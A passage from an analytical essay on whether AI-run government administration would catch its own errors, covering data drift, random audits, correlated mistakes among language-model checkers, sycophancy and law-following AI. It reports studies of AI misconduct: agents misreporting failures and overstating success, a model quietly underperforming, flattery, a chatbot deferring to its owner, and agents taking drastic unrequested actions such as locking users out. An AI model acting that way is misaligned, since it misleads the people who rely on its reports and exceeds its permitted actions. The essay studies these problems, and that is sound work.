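By a common rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change and anything higher means a substantial one. In the recession example there are two groups, and the index is

(0.15 − 0.05) × ln(0.15 / 0.05) + (0.85 − 0.95) × ln(0.85 / 0.95) = 0.12.

By the rule of thumb, this is a small change, although the agency's error rate has risen by more than four-fifths. The index can also give a false alarm. If the share of people who apply by phone instead of computer rises from 30 to 60 per cent, the index is 0.38, even if nobody's entitlement changes. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports that the inputs in a fraud dataset shifted over time, but a model trained on the earliest period showed no significant loss of performance later.

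In the flat-sharing example, the index is zero because the share of applicants who live with another adult has not changed. The index therefore does not detect this kind of concept drift.

More elaborate monitoring has the same weakness. Solozobov altered a public dataset of 590,540 online payments to create different kinds of drift, then monitored the inputs, the model's scores and its confidence in them. Together these measures detected drift every time the inputs changed, but they missed it when only the relation between the inputs and fraud had changed. The drift was artificial and the model deliberately simple, but a better model would not solve the problem, because without the true outcomes a monitor cannot detect drift that changes neither the inputs nor the scores.

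Solozobov also lists indirect signs that can reveal concept drift, though often weeks late. These include customer complaints, the number of cases that staff send for manual review, and how often staff override the model. The last two depend on staff, so a ruler who dismissed the staff would have only the complaints.

### Checking a random sample

The remedy is to pick cases at random and investigate each one afresh, using evidence from outside the system. If an audit of *n* cases finds an error rate of *e*, the margin of error is about

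1.96 × √(*e* × (1 − *e*) / *n*).

If an audit of 1,000 cases finds 5 per cent of them wrong, the true rate is probably between 3.65 and 6.35 per cent, a margin of 1.35 percentage points. Auditing 1,000 cases a year would very likely have caught the effect of the recession, since the measured error rate would have risen from about 3.4 per cent, give or take 1.1 points, to about 6.2 per cent, give or take 1.5. The same audit would catch the flat-sharing error. It works for any kind of drift because investigators check the facts of each case directly.

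The size of the country makes almost no difference either. A sample of 1,000 is about as precise for ten million decisions as for 100,000. But it is much less precise for small groups. In a normal year, only about 50 of the 1,000 applicants would have irregular income, and the margin of error for them alone would be 13 points. An agency can reduce this to 4 points by sampling 500 people from each group, but it has to identify the groups beforehand, and it might not think of flatmates.

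Refusals, like approvals, need auditing, but an investigator can't check all of them. He can't establish, for example, whether a trader would have repaid a loan she never received. The bank has to lend to some of the people its model would refuse, again chosen at random. If it lends to 200 traders and only ten default, it has learned that the model is out of date. If trade has not recovered, about 80 will default, and the ruler will see the loss in the accounts but not the evidence it bought that the model is still accurate.

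### Who establishes the facts

As part of their ordinary work, officials interview applicants, visit homes and ask for payslips. Their conclusions give engineers ground truth for testing a model. Human Services relied on such work when it checked averaged debts in 2014. If software makes every decision, later records mostly contain the software's own decisions.

An automated state would therefore have to pay people to find out the truth, but it would not need many. If an investigator can check four cases a day, a sample of 1,000 cases would take one investigator 250 working days. A state that audited 50 programmes four times a year, with a sample of that size each time, would need about 230 investigators, far fewer than the civil servants it had replaced.

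Keeping investigators good at their work would be harder. Twenty years after full automation, few people would have handled real files as the Robodebt compliance officers had, so investigators would have to learn from the audits. They would also have to persuade frightened people to talk to them.

The state could try to find substitutes for investigators. Solozobov suggests producing approximate answers from other data, such as alerts from card networks. He warns that errors accumulate unless somebody periodically checks the answers against real outcomes, and that fraudsters may learn to manipulate them. With such substitutes, the state could use fewer investigators but would still need some.

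Some official records are misleading even when they are accurate. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a model that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risk, using 280 variables from seven official sources. Of the children who were separated from their families, the model had scored roughly one in four as not at risk. But separating a child is usually an official decision, so if the model scored a child in danger as not at risk and no official had noticed the danger, the score would count as correct. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

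### Drift in working models

The best measurements of drift come from health care, because hospitals record what happens to patients whether or not a model flagged them. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses to estimate more than five million veterans' risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. The model, trained on records from 2016, went into use in 2019.

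Kolla and colleagues found that, among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who went into hospital or died within 90 days fell from 18.3 per cent in the 2016 data to 14.3 per cent by the end of 2020. This drop meant about 18,288 more false alarms. It also made one of the department's quality measures less reliable, because that measure tracks how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care.

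The model remained almost as good at telling sick veterans from healthy ones. The tenth of veterans it flagged included about 48 per cent of those who went into hospital or died, both at the beginning and at the end. But these outcomes fell from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent of all veterans, and because the model always flags a tenth of the population, it produced more false alarms. This is mostly label shift. It may also be partly a problem with the ground truth, since some sick veterans probably stayed away from hospital during the pandemic and so counted as healthy.

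Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. Most of the changes came with the pandemic, so a model that had passed every check for two years could still deteriorate within months. They removed the variables that had shifted most and retrained the model, but this did not reduce the drift.

Other models last much longer. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models on patients admitted to intensive care in Hong Kong's public hospitals in 2018. It measured how often a model rated a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. A model trained on patients from 2008 did so 85 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for one trained on patients from 2017. The signs that somebody is dying change slowly, but rents, jobs and benefit rules can change in a year, so administrative models are likely to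 lose accuracy faster.

Outcomes can also improve over time. In Barcelona, the gap between the rates at which men and women reached a shortlist narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. An agency that relied on a single audit from either year would have misjudged the gap in the other.

A company usually finds out about drift because it loses money. The American property firm Zillow used an algorithm to price the houses it bought. Because it had to resell them, it found out within months that it had paid too much for thousands of them, and it closed its home-buying business in 2021. A state that wrongly refuses benefits gets no such warning, because the refusals appear in its accounts only as savings.

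### Language models that age or change without warning

An AI official built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, also has less information about events after its training data end. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) notes that even large models such as GPT-4 and Gemini perform worse on data from after their training period. It also compares a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month, and the gap between them widens over time.

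Engineers can give a language model current laws and benefit rates before it decides a case, but what it learned in training about what is normal is harder to update. A model trained before rents doubled might treat an honest claim for housing costs as suspicious.

The supplier may also change the model. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 in "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" (2023). The March 2023 version could tell whether a number was prime 84 per cent of the time, but the June version could do so only 51 per cent of the time. Current models are far better at arithmetic, but an agency that uses a supplier's latest version still can't be sure that next month's decisions will follow the same logic as this month's.

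A ruler could avoid such surprises by running his own copy of the model and never changing it, but the copy would become more outdated each year. If he accepts updates, his engineers can test every new version on 1,000 old cases with known answers. This would reveal changes in the model, but because the cases are old, he would also need fresh audits to detect changes in society.

### Training data from frightened people

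A repressive government has less useful data to train on. Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, argues that people who fear punishment hide what they think, so a model can learn less from their posts and answers. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, he called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". The idea applies the dictator's information problem, in which frightened advisers withhold the truth, to training data.

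*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes Yang's test of the argument on censorship software. Yang scored ten million Weibo posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. The AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression. The loss of accuracy was greater in political crises, when people start to say what they think. The software then has to classify language that people had been too careful to use, at the time when censors most need the software.

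Training on more censored posts hardly improved accuracy, but adding posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, outside the government's control, improved it significantly. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) conclude that data from democracies are valuable to repressive governments. A ruler who benefits from this relies on other countries staying free, and even then, as Farrell points out, people abroad don't talk about quite the same things as people at home.

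The experiment measured how well software recognises forbidden posts, which is a very different task from deciding who should get a child allowance. Most families have no reason to hide whether their child is at school, so a model trained on their answers should work about as well in a dictatorship as elsewhere. The problem is likely to be serious where an honest answer is dangerous, for example when the government asks people about undeclared earnings or their opinion of a local official.

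Repression also adds false material to the data. In one test from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), described by Fortune (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues took Llama 2, an open Meta model that had seen little or no Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted Chinese news examples. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time. The original called China an autocracy, but after 64,000 examples the retrained version described it as democratic. According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese media or general Chinese text.

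Llama 2 is a small, old model, and the researchers added the material on purpose, but a ruler could produce the same effect by accident. If he required newspapers to report record harvests and his engineers trained a model on those newspapers, the model's briefings would repeat his own propaganda. He might not realize this, whereas Mao knew that his local officials exaggerated.

### People who learn what the model looks for

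People who know that a model is judging them change their behaviour, which causes more drift. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how people under surveillance invent slang, change their routes, leave their phones at home and move from public posts to private chats. In November 2022, before China reversed its zero-Covid policy, protesters held up blank sheets of paper, so censors had no forbidden words to find.

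Something similar could happen to the benefits agency. Once people learn that it treats two adults at one address as a couple, some couples will register at separate addresses. The rule then mostly catches flatmates, who have nothing to hide and so don't register elsewhere. If the agency rewrites the rule, people will learn the new one too.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also stress that dissidents are rare. If ten people in a million are a real threat, a program that is 99 per cent accurate will find nearly all of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. A program that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 would raise just ten false alarms, so their claim that no amount of processing power can change this goes too far. Adaptation is the better reason to doubt that programs will ever become that accurate. A state without a large security bureaucracy could retrain its models faster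 than the governments Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, but it would still need correct, recent examples of people who are trying hard to hide.

Officials also distort the data, leaving out incidents or exaggerating threats to suit their leaders. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly gave red Covid health codes to people whose bank deposits had been frozen, to stop them travelling to a protest. A model trained on those records would have learned to associate frozen deposits with infection. Replacing local officials with software would prevent some of this distortion, though Anastasopoulos and Lian note that companies selling surveillance systems also exaggerate the systems' reliability. Their evidence consists of examples, mostly from China, Russia and Iran, and does not show how quickly any surveillance model lost accuracy.

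### Models that confirm their own mistakes

Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could lead authoritarian rulers further into error. A ruler's beliefs influence what his engineers tell a model to look for and how they interpret the results, and he then takes the output as independent evidence that he was right. They were replying to the historian Yuval Harari, who has argued that AI could turn the concentration of information, which handicapped dictatorships in the twentieth century, into their decisive advantage.

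They give the example of a program that sends police to neighbourhoods with many arrests. Suppose that 5 per cent of households in each of two districts break some rule, but the police have always disliked district A, which accounts for 80 per cent of past arrests. The program therefore sends 800 of its 1,000 inspections to A and 200 to B. The inspectors find 40 offenders in A and ten in B, so A again accounts for 80 per cent, and the program divides its inspections the same way the next year. More data will never correct the mistake, because each year's results match those of the year before.

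An analyst could correct this error by dividing offences by inspections, which gives 5 per cent in both districts. That requires a record of the inspections that found nothing, and offences that inspectors can establish as facts. If the program is meant to detect disloyalty, and the police decide who is disloyal partly from the program's score, the rate per inspection will also be higher in district A.

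Democracies have such loops too. Farrell and colleagues argue that people there can see the bias and protest against it, while in a dictatorship officials share the software's biases and outsiders risk punishment for objecting. Robodebt suggests that protest works slowly even in a democracy. Rulers sometimes discover problems themselves. Farrell and colleagues report that Xi Jinping acknowledged that officials had moved poor people into city flats to improve the poverty figures, and that he questioned uniform numerical targets.

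Farrell later described the 2022 essay's claims as plausible rather than proven, and welcomed Yang's experiment as the first real evidence for a similar argument. The experiment shows that repression makes training data worse, but not that a whole government can convince itself of something false.

Random inspections would break the loop in the example. If the program had to assign 200 of its 1,000 inspections to households chosen at random from both districts, inspectors would find about five offenders per hundred of these households in each district. The ruler would have to let them search the homes of people he trusted and use a fifth of his inspections on places where the program predicted few offenders.

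## Whether AI officials would catch and report each other's errors

Random inspections need people to carry them out. A ruler who had dismissed his officials might prefer AI systems to check one another, since software can review every decision overnight at little expense. Officials check one another too, as when the supervisor in the allowance example rang two neighbouring offices before writing to the ministry. But a second AI system helps only if it avoids repeating the first one's mistakes and reports what it finds.

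### What extra checkers add

In "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication, which administrative reformers often regard as waste. He used the example of a car with two separate brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten, and neither failure affects the other, both fail together one time in a hundred.

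The same arithmetic applies to checkers. If five independent checkers each miss an error 20 per cent of the time, all five miss it 0.2⁵ = 0.03 per cent of the time. Five copies of one model tend to miss the same errors, so all five miss it about 20 per cent of the time. Most real panels fall somewhere in between. Suppose that the checkers behave like copies with probability *c* and are otherwise independent. If each misses a share *q* of errors, the share that all *n* of them miss is

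*c* × *q* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ.

With *c* at 0.6, 12 per cent of errors get past all five checkers. Fifty checkers would do no better, because adding checkers shrinks only the second term. Errors that several checkers make on the same cases are called correlated errors. Five checkers are still clearly better than one, which would miss 20 per cent. Jonathan Bendor, who studied overlapping transit agencies in American cities in *Parallel Systems* (1985), argued that duplication can be worthwhile even when failures are partly related.

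Extra checkers also raise more false alarms. The table assumes that each of the five wrongly objects to 2 per cent of sound decisions.

| How the five checkers' errors are related | Errors missed if one objection is enough | Errors missed if three must object | Sound decisions flagged if one objection is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.03% | 5.8% | 9.6% |
| Alike with probability 0.6 | 12.0% | 14.3% | 5.0% |
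| Copies of one model | 20% | 20% | 2% |

If one objection is enough to flag a file, independent checkers catch almost every error, but they also wrongly flag about 19,000 of 200,000 error-free files, which someone then has to review. If three checkers must object, there are hardly any false alarms, but far more errors are missed.

The political scientist Scott Sagan has pointed out that guards at nuclear sites may slacken when they know that others are watching too. Software checkers may not share this human weakness.

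### How alike language models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. The 60 per cent figure leaves out how often two models err on the same question, so it is not the *c* in the formula. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay an allowance, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer, so only how often they err on the same case matters.

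Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often AI models make the same errors. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and each model was wrong about a third of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened about once in 25,000 pairs.

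Kohli converts the average correlation between two models' errors, *r*, into a number of independent votes that *k* models are worth:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

With *r* at 0.39, nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding similar models can never raise this number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the majority did worse than the best model. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

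The *c* in the earlier formula is also the correlation between any two checkers. At Kohli's average correlation, about 8 per cent of errors would get past all five checkers if each misses 20 per cent. People also share errors, though apparently fewer. Kohli's figure for human annotators is between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. But the sentence pairs were often ambiguous, so some of the "wrong" answers were probably defensible.

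*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests something closer to an official's work. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so some model had given the right answer in nine out of ten of the majority's mistakes, although a few of these were probably lucky guesses. A majority vote discards these dissenting answers, but an investigator who looked into disputed cases could use them.

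Forecasts may have the same problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which by Kohli's formula makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, taken from earlier research. That comparison may exaggerate the difference, because any two sensible forecasters will both be wrong when something unlikely happens.

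Kim and colleagues found that better models make more similar mistakes, as did Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions by chance, so Goel and colleagues counted only the agreement beyond that expected by chance. But better models also make fewer mistakes. If progress cut each checker's misses from 20 to 5 per cent while raising *c* from 0.4 to 0.8, five checkers would together miss 4 per cent of errors instead of 8. The ruler would be better off, though nearly all of the gain would come from the better model rather than from having five checkers.

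Buying AI models from different suppliers does not guarantee different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company resembled each other more than average. But they also found that one model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

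A citizen who appeals from one AI office to another could therefore get the same refusal each time. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, up to 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants that an AI model ranked highest. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants received no interview when each firm used a randomly chosen model, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had picked applicants at random. All the firms were filling the same job, so many of these applicants may have been unsuitable, but anyone the models misjudged had few other chances of an interview.

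### Models that grade their own work

A state might also have a model review its own decisions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Work of this quality needs careful review, but a model that favoured its own output might believe a program's account of the mountain districts over the clerk's.

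*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight of 20 models favoured their own output, nine were biased against it and three showed almost no bias.

Some apparent favouritism comes from inability, since a model that can't solve a problem will often approve a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote the answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by using other models of similar ability as a baseline. This removed almost all of the measured self-preference on a set of mathematics problems, but seven of 11 models still showed it on a broader multiple-choice test. Using a different judge may correct favouritism, but a judge that can't solve the problem needs outside evidence.

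A model that checks another model's work may share its blind spots. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being marked. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as right, but only 67 per cent of a more accurate Llama model's. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen without favouritism, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself.

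A model can also mistake its own error for a fact about the world. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, tested other models. Astra limited the length of their output so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The allowance software made much the same mistake when it took a blank entry to mean that a pupil had left school.

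Models may also overstate their success. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to discover a new training technique. The agents' best results achieved only 15 per cent of the improvement from a technique that human researchers had found, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

### Whether the ruler would hear bad news

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to tell users what they seem to want to hear. It comes partly from training, in which developers ask people to rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to earn higher ratings. If the raters like agreement, the model learns to agree. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

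*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three leading chatbots would change their answers to mathematical and medical questions when a user disputed them. They did so in 58 per cent of cases. Most of the changes corrected an error, but in 15 per cent of all cases the chatbot switched to a wrong answer. In "Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence" (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the percentages may be out of date, but a ruler who chose advisers by how much he liked their answers would still tend to choose ones that flattered him.

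An ordinary accuracy test can easily miss this problem. Suppose a ruler is right 90 per cent of the time, and an AI adviser always agrees with him when he is right but contradicts him only half the time when he is wrong. The adviser is then right 95 per cent of the time but leaves half of the ruler's mistakes uncorrected.

The ruler has a remedy that he wouldn't have with human yes men. Officials usually know what he thinks, but engineers can withhold his opinions from the program that writes his reports. They can also run the program twice on the same files, telling it once that he supports the policy and once that he opposes it. If the reports differ, the program is tailoring them to his opinion.

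### What training for loyalty would add

Suppose the engineers of a ruler who has seized power train an AI official on his ratings, and he approves of 80 per cent of reports that a policy is working but only 40 per cent of reports that it is failing. Training would then push the system towards reporting success, whether or not the policy was working. He could correct this by rewarding accuracy, but only on matters where he had another way to learn the facts.

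A model may defer to its owner even without a direct instruction. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had looked for what the company or Musk might have said to align itself with the company, and xAI changed the model's instructions.

A loyal system could still report bad news. If it served the ruler's long-term interests, it would tell him about the 6,000 pupils, because he might prefer to fix the mistake before their parents blamed him. To train such a system, engineers would need examples of unwelcome reports that deserve a high rating. Somebody would have to write down in advance how the ruler's policies might fail, and a frightened engineer might leave out the worst failures.

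Training every system to be loyal to the same man would also make their errors more alike. Five models from different developers might have different gaps in their knowledge, but if all five were trained to protect his opinions, they would tend to make the same errors on questions where he was wrong.

### When models report wrongdoing

Some models have reported wrongdoing without being told to. In May 2025 Anthropic described tests in which its Claude Opus 4 model found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. When the model had access to a computer and instructions to take initiative, it frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of their systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement.

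*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) staged a wider range of misconduct and found that reporting rates varied widely between model families. Models reported more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when their task was complicated or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. An AI official would normally have both a complicated task and a detailed workflow, so these results suggest that it would seldom report anything unless its designers made reporting part of the job.

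The tests mostly involve dramatic offences, which are easier to recognise than a mishandled blank entry. Models can also accuse people wrongly. In Anthropic's tests of 14 models in October 2025, some tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. If a state's software made ten million decisions a year and wrongly reported wrongdoing in one of every thousand, it would produce 10,000 unfounded reports a year. A model may also not report its own failings. OpenAI found in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some tasks without disclosing it.

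It also matters who receives the report. A model that emails a regulator or a newspaper achieves little if the ruler controls both. If it reports to the ruler instead, it may expose the wrong people. A vigilant AI colleague might have reported the clerk who held back files in the allowance example and the Chinese officials who hid grain sales from Beijing, because they were all breaking their instructions.

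### AI that obeys the law before its user

In "Law-Following AI" (2025), legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws and refuse orders that would break them. They worry about "AI henchmen" that would be loyal to their user but, unlike human accomplices, would not fear prison. They consider this danger especially serious in government.

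A refusal by software could be more effective than a refusal by officials, because a few clerks can block only some of the wrongful stoppages in their own districts, while a system that identified a rule as unlawful could block all of them on the first night. Robodebt would not have happened if a law-following system had calculated Australia's welfare debts and concluded that income averaging was unlawful.

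An AI system might not have concluded that Robodebt was unlawful, because the government's own lawyers disagreed. A system that refused whenever the law was in doubt would block many legitimate programmes, but one that refused only in clear cases would probably have let Robodebt proceed. The best model in the Colombian test got almost one in ten legal questions wrong. A human lawyer's colleagues may disagree when she misreads the law, but a misreading by a single AI system would apply across the whole government.

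Such a system also needs the facts. In the allowance example, the law entitles pupils who are still at school to the money, so stopping their payments is unlawful. But a system that checks only the register would classify stopping them as lawful.

Opponents could also object on democratic grounds, as supporters of Schedule Policy/Career object to officials who resist an elected government. If the same model ran every department, the government would find a mistaken refusal hard to overrule. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal therefore works best where courts can quickly settle what the law requires.

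Law-following AI could hinder someone who is trying to seize power, because he would have to change the law or the model first, and others might notice. It offers much less protection once he has succeeded. He can then rewrite the law, and harmful policies can be official, as the grain quotas that starved Chinese villages were. He can also retrain the model if he controls it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in "Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety" (2023) that fine-tuning an OpenAI model of the time on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, was enough to undo many of its refusals.

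### The Chancellor Trap

Even an honest report or refusal is useless if the software that prepares the ruler's papers leaves it out. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that leaders can keep their formal authority but lose real power to whatever selects and drafts the documents they read.

Niu takes the idea from Chinese history. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who began by carrying messages came to decide which ones the emperor saw first. Under the Ming, secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could reject it, but then he had to work through the matter himself, so the draft usually became the decision. Niu compares the eunuchs to the search software that selects documents for an AI system, and the secretaries to a language model that drafts a reply. Software can have this effect without any ambition, simply because checking a draft takes much longer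 than signing it.

Niu compared ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. In years after a country's online public services improved, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure there. A rise of 0.1 on an index from 0 to 1 was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. The estimate is imprecise, and one of the two main versions of the test relies on only six countries. Niu also concedes that these countries may have had fewer failures. The database depends on news reports about AI, and Niu did not measure what any leader knew.

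Robodebt is one of Niu's main examples. Niu argues that the automated system insulated the Cabinet from the effects of its policy and kept a disastrous scheme going long after complaints would have overwhelmed a manual bureaucracy. The record supports only part of this. Automation took most files away from the officers who could have recognised false debts. But people misled the Cabinet and the Ombudsman, and ministers kept defending the scheme after newspapers had described the harm. So human intermediaries can also keep facts from leaders, and leaders can ignore facts they already have.

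Niu's most useful proposal is that a system preparing a briefing should also record which documents it found and left out, and why. This would work better with software than with officials. In 2015 such a record could have shown ministers that the Cabinet submission omitted the lawyers' advice. Niu also wants each important draft to come with a written case against it, a compulsory pause before approval, and auditors who don't work for the team that improves the system. These measures take time, and they depend on the ruler choosing to keep them when he or she could switch them off.

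### What AI checkers could do well

A ruler who did want to find his mistakes could choose models for their differences. The correlation between two models' errors in Kohli's test ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Two checkers both miss a share

*q*² + *r* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

of errors, so if each misses 20 per cent, the least similar pair would together miss about 7 per cent and the most similar pair about 14. Two independent checkers would miss 4 per cent.

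Giving the checkers different evidence may help even more than using different models. If five very different models consult the school register, they will all find the same blank entry. If one of them also telephones headmasters and another looks at exam entries, those two could find evidence that contradicts the register, even if they are copies of the same model.

Software can also read every file and find patterns that a sample would miss. Suppose 60 of the 6,000 affected families had sent in a headmaster's letter. An auditor who sampled 500 of the 200,000 files would probably see none of these letters. A program that read every file and recognised the contradiction in four-fifths of the letters would find 48, all from the mountain districts. Fear of a supervisor would not stop it from reporting them, and it could send the list to the ruler the same night.

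Engineers could test such a system by planting 1,000 faulty files among the real ones every week, counting how many each checker caught, and replacing checkers that kept missing the same ones. Few human offices would tolerate such testing. It would measure *c* directly, but only for the kinds of fault the engineers had thought to plant. The programmer who wrote the allowance software had not expected blank entries, and an engineer who made the same assumption would not have planted any.

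## Whether automated administration finds its errors sooner than human bureaucracies do

Human bureaucracies can also miss a mistake for decades. In 2021 Britain's National Audit Office reported that the government had underpaid about 134,000 pensioners by more than £1 billion in total, and that some of the errors dated back to 1985. The rules were complicated, the computers were old, and staff had to work out many pensions by hand. Most of the underpaid pensioners were women, and few knew that the state owed them anything. Officials then had to search hundreds of thousands of files to find those affected.

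Good software would probably have made fewer of these mistakes and could have corrected them much faster. It is less clear whether the software would find a fault in the rule itself any sooner.

### Complete records and instant repairs

Software can record every fact it used and every step it took. An investigator who wants to know why a clerk refused a family in March has to rely on the clerk's memory and notes. With a log, the investigator could see that the program found a blank entry and read it as "not enrolled". Engineers could then correct the rule, run it again on all 200,000 families and compare the results to find the 6,000 wrong decisions. A clerk cannot decide last year's cases again as if she had never seen them. Rerunning works only if the agency has kept the old program and the old data, but keeping them costs little.

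Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, credits AI with two abilities that people lack, connectivity and updatability. If scientists identify a new disease, nobody can immediately teach every human doctor about it, but an engineer could update billions of AI doctors in a split second. Harari concludes that in some kinds of work it might make sense to replace everyone, even if some people still do it better than machines.

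Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could favour dictatorships because it lets a central system handle more data, a view that Farrell, Newman and Wallace disputed. In the twentieth century, nobody could process all of a country's information in one place fast enough to make good decisions. Machine learning can, and it works better with more data, so a government with full records on a billion people would have better algorithms than one with partial records on a million. The extra data would help a ruler notice faint patterns, but if all the records came from one faulty register, they would all have the same fault.

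One of Harari's own examples shows that people also need to be able to check the software's output. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted "Good morning!" on Facebook with a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer. Translation software rendered the greeting as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him. They released him once they realised the software was wrong. Anyone who read Arabic could check the translation against the original post, but if software had also done the checking, he might have been kept in prison.

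In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply similar ideas to the civil service, considering AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of decision. In one version, a single vast system handles an agency's work by making copies of itself that share what they know. In another, separate AI agents fill the posts officials now hold. In both, Bullock et al. expect people in similar situations to get similar decisions, and auditing tools to analyse the results as they come in.

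Bullock and colleagues blame some of the harm from earlier automation on overly simple software. The US tax agency's automated audits, for instance, concentrate on people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules to check. Bullock and colleagues think more capable AI could take account of unusual circumstances and also check the complicated returns of the rich.

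Uniform treatment can also expose a bad rule. In 2022 an American regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty crossings, as many human drivers do. This is illegal, but police usually overlook it. Bullock and colleagues suggest that automated enforcement will reveal badly written laws that people have tolerated only because officials applied them leniently.

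An important argument against the clerk in the allowance example is that, by quietly keeping some families' payments going, she gave them no reason to complain. If clerks hold back half of the wrongful stoppages, the ministry will probably receive about half as many complaints. Software that stopped all 6,000 payments on the first night would do more harm at first, but it would also cause a louder protest if people dared to protest.

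### Orders that arrive intact

Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote mostly about companies in *Where We Are Headed* (2025). Like Williamson, he thinks an order loses something at each level, partly because some managers ignore it or carry it out half-heartedly. He expects AI agents to end this problem in many business processes and reduce it in others. He also expects information to reach the people in charge quickly and accurately.

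When a policy fails in a human bureaucracy, the leader can't easily tell whether the policy was wrong or his officials carried it out badly, and he has a strong incentive to blame the officials. If automated agents had carried out his orders exactly, it would be clearer that the orders were at fault.

But Ball does not expect the agents to be perfectly reliable. He compares them with driverless taxis, which still need remote staff to help stuck cars. A service that makes ten million decisions a year and gets 99 per cent of them right still makes 100,000 mistakes. He also expects organisations with AI agents to be more top-heavy and perhaps far more variable, so their results would depend more on whether the person at the top was right.

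### How much officials disagree

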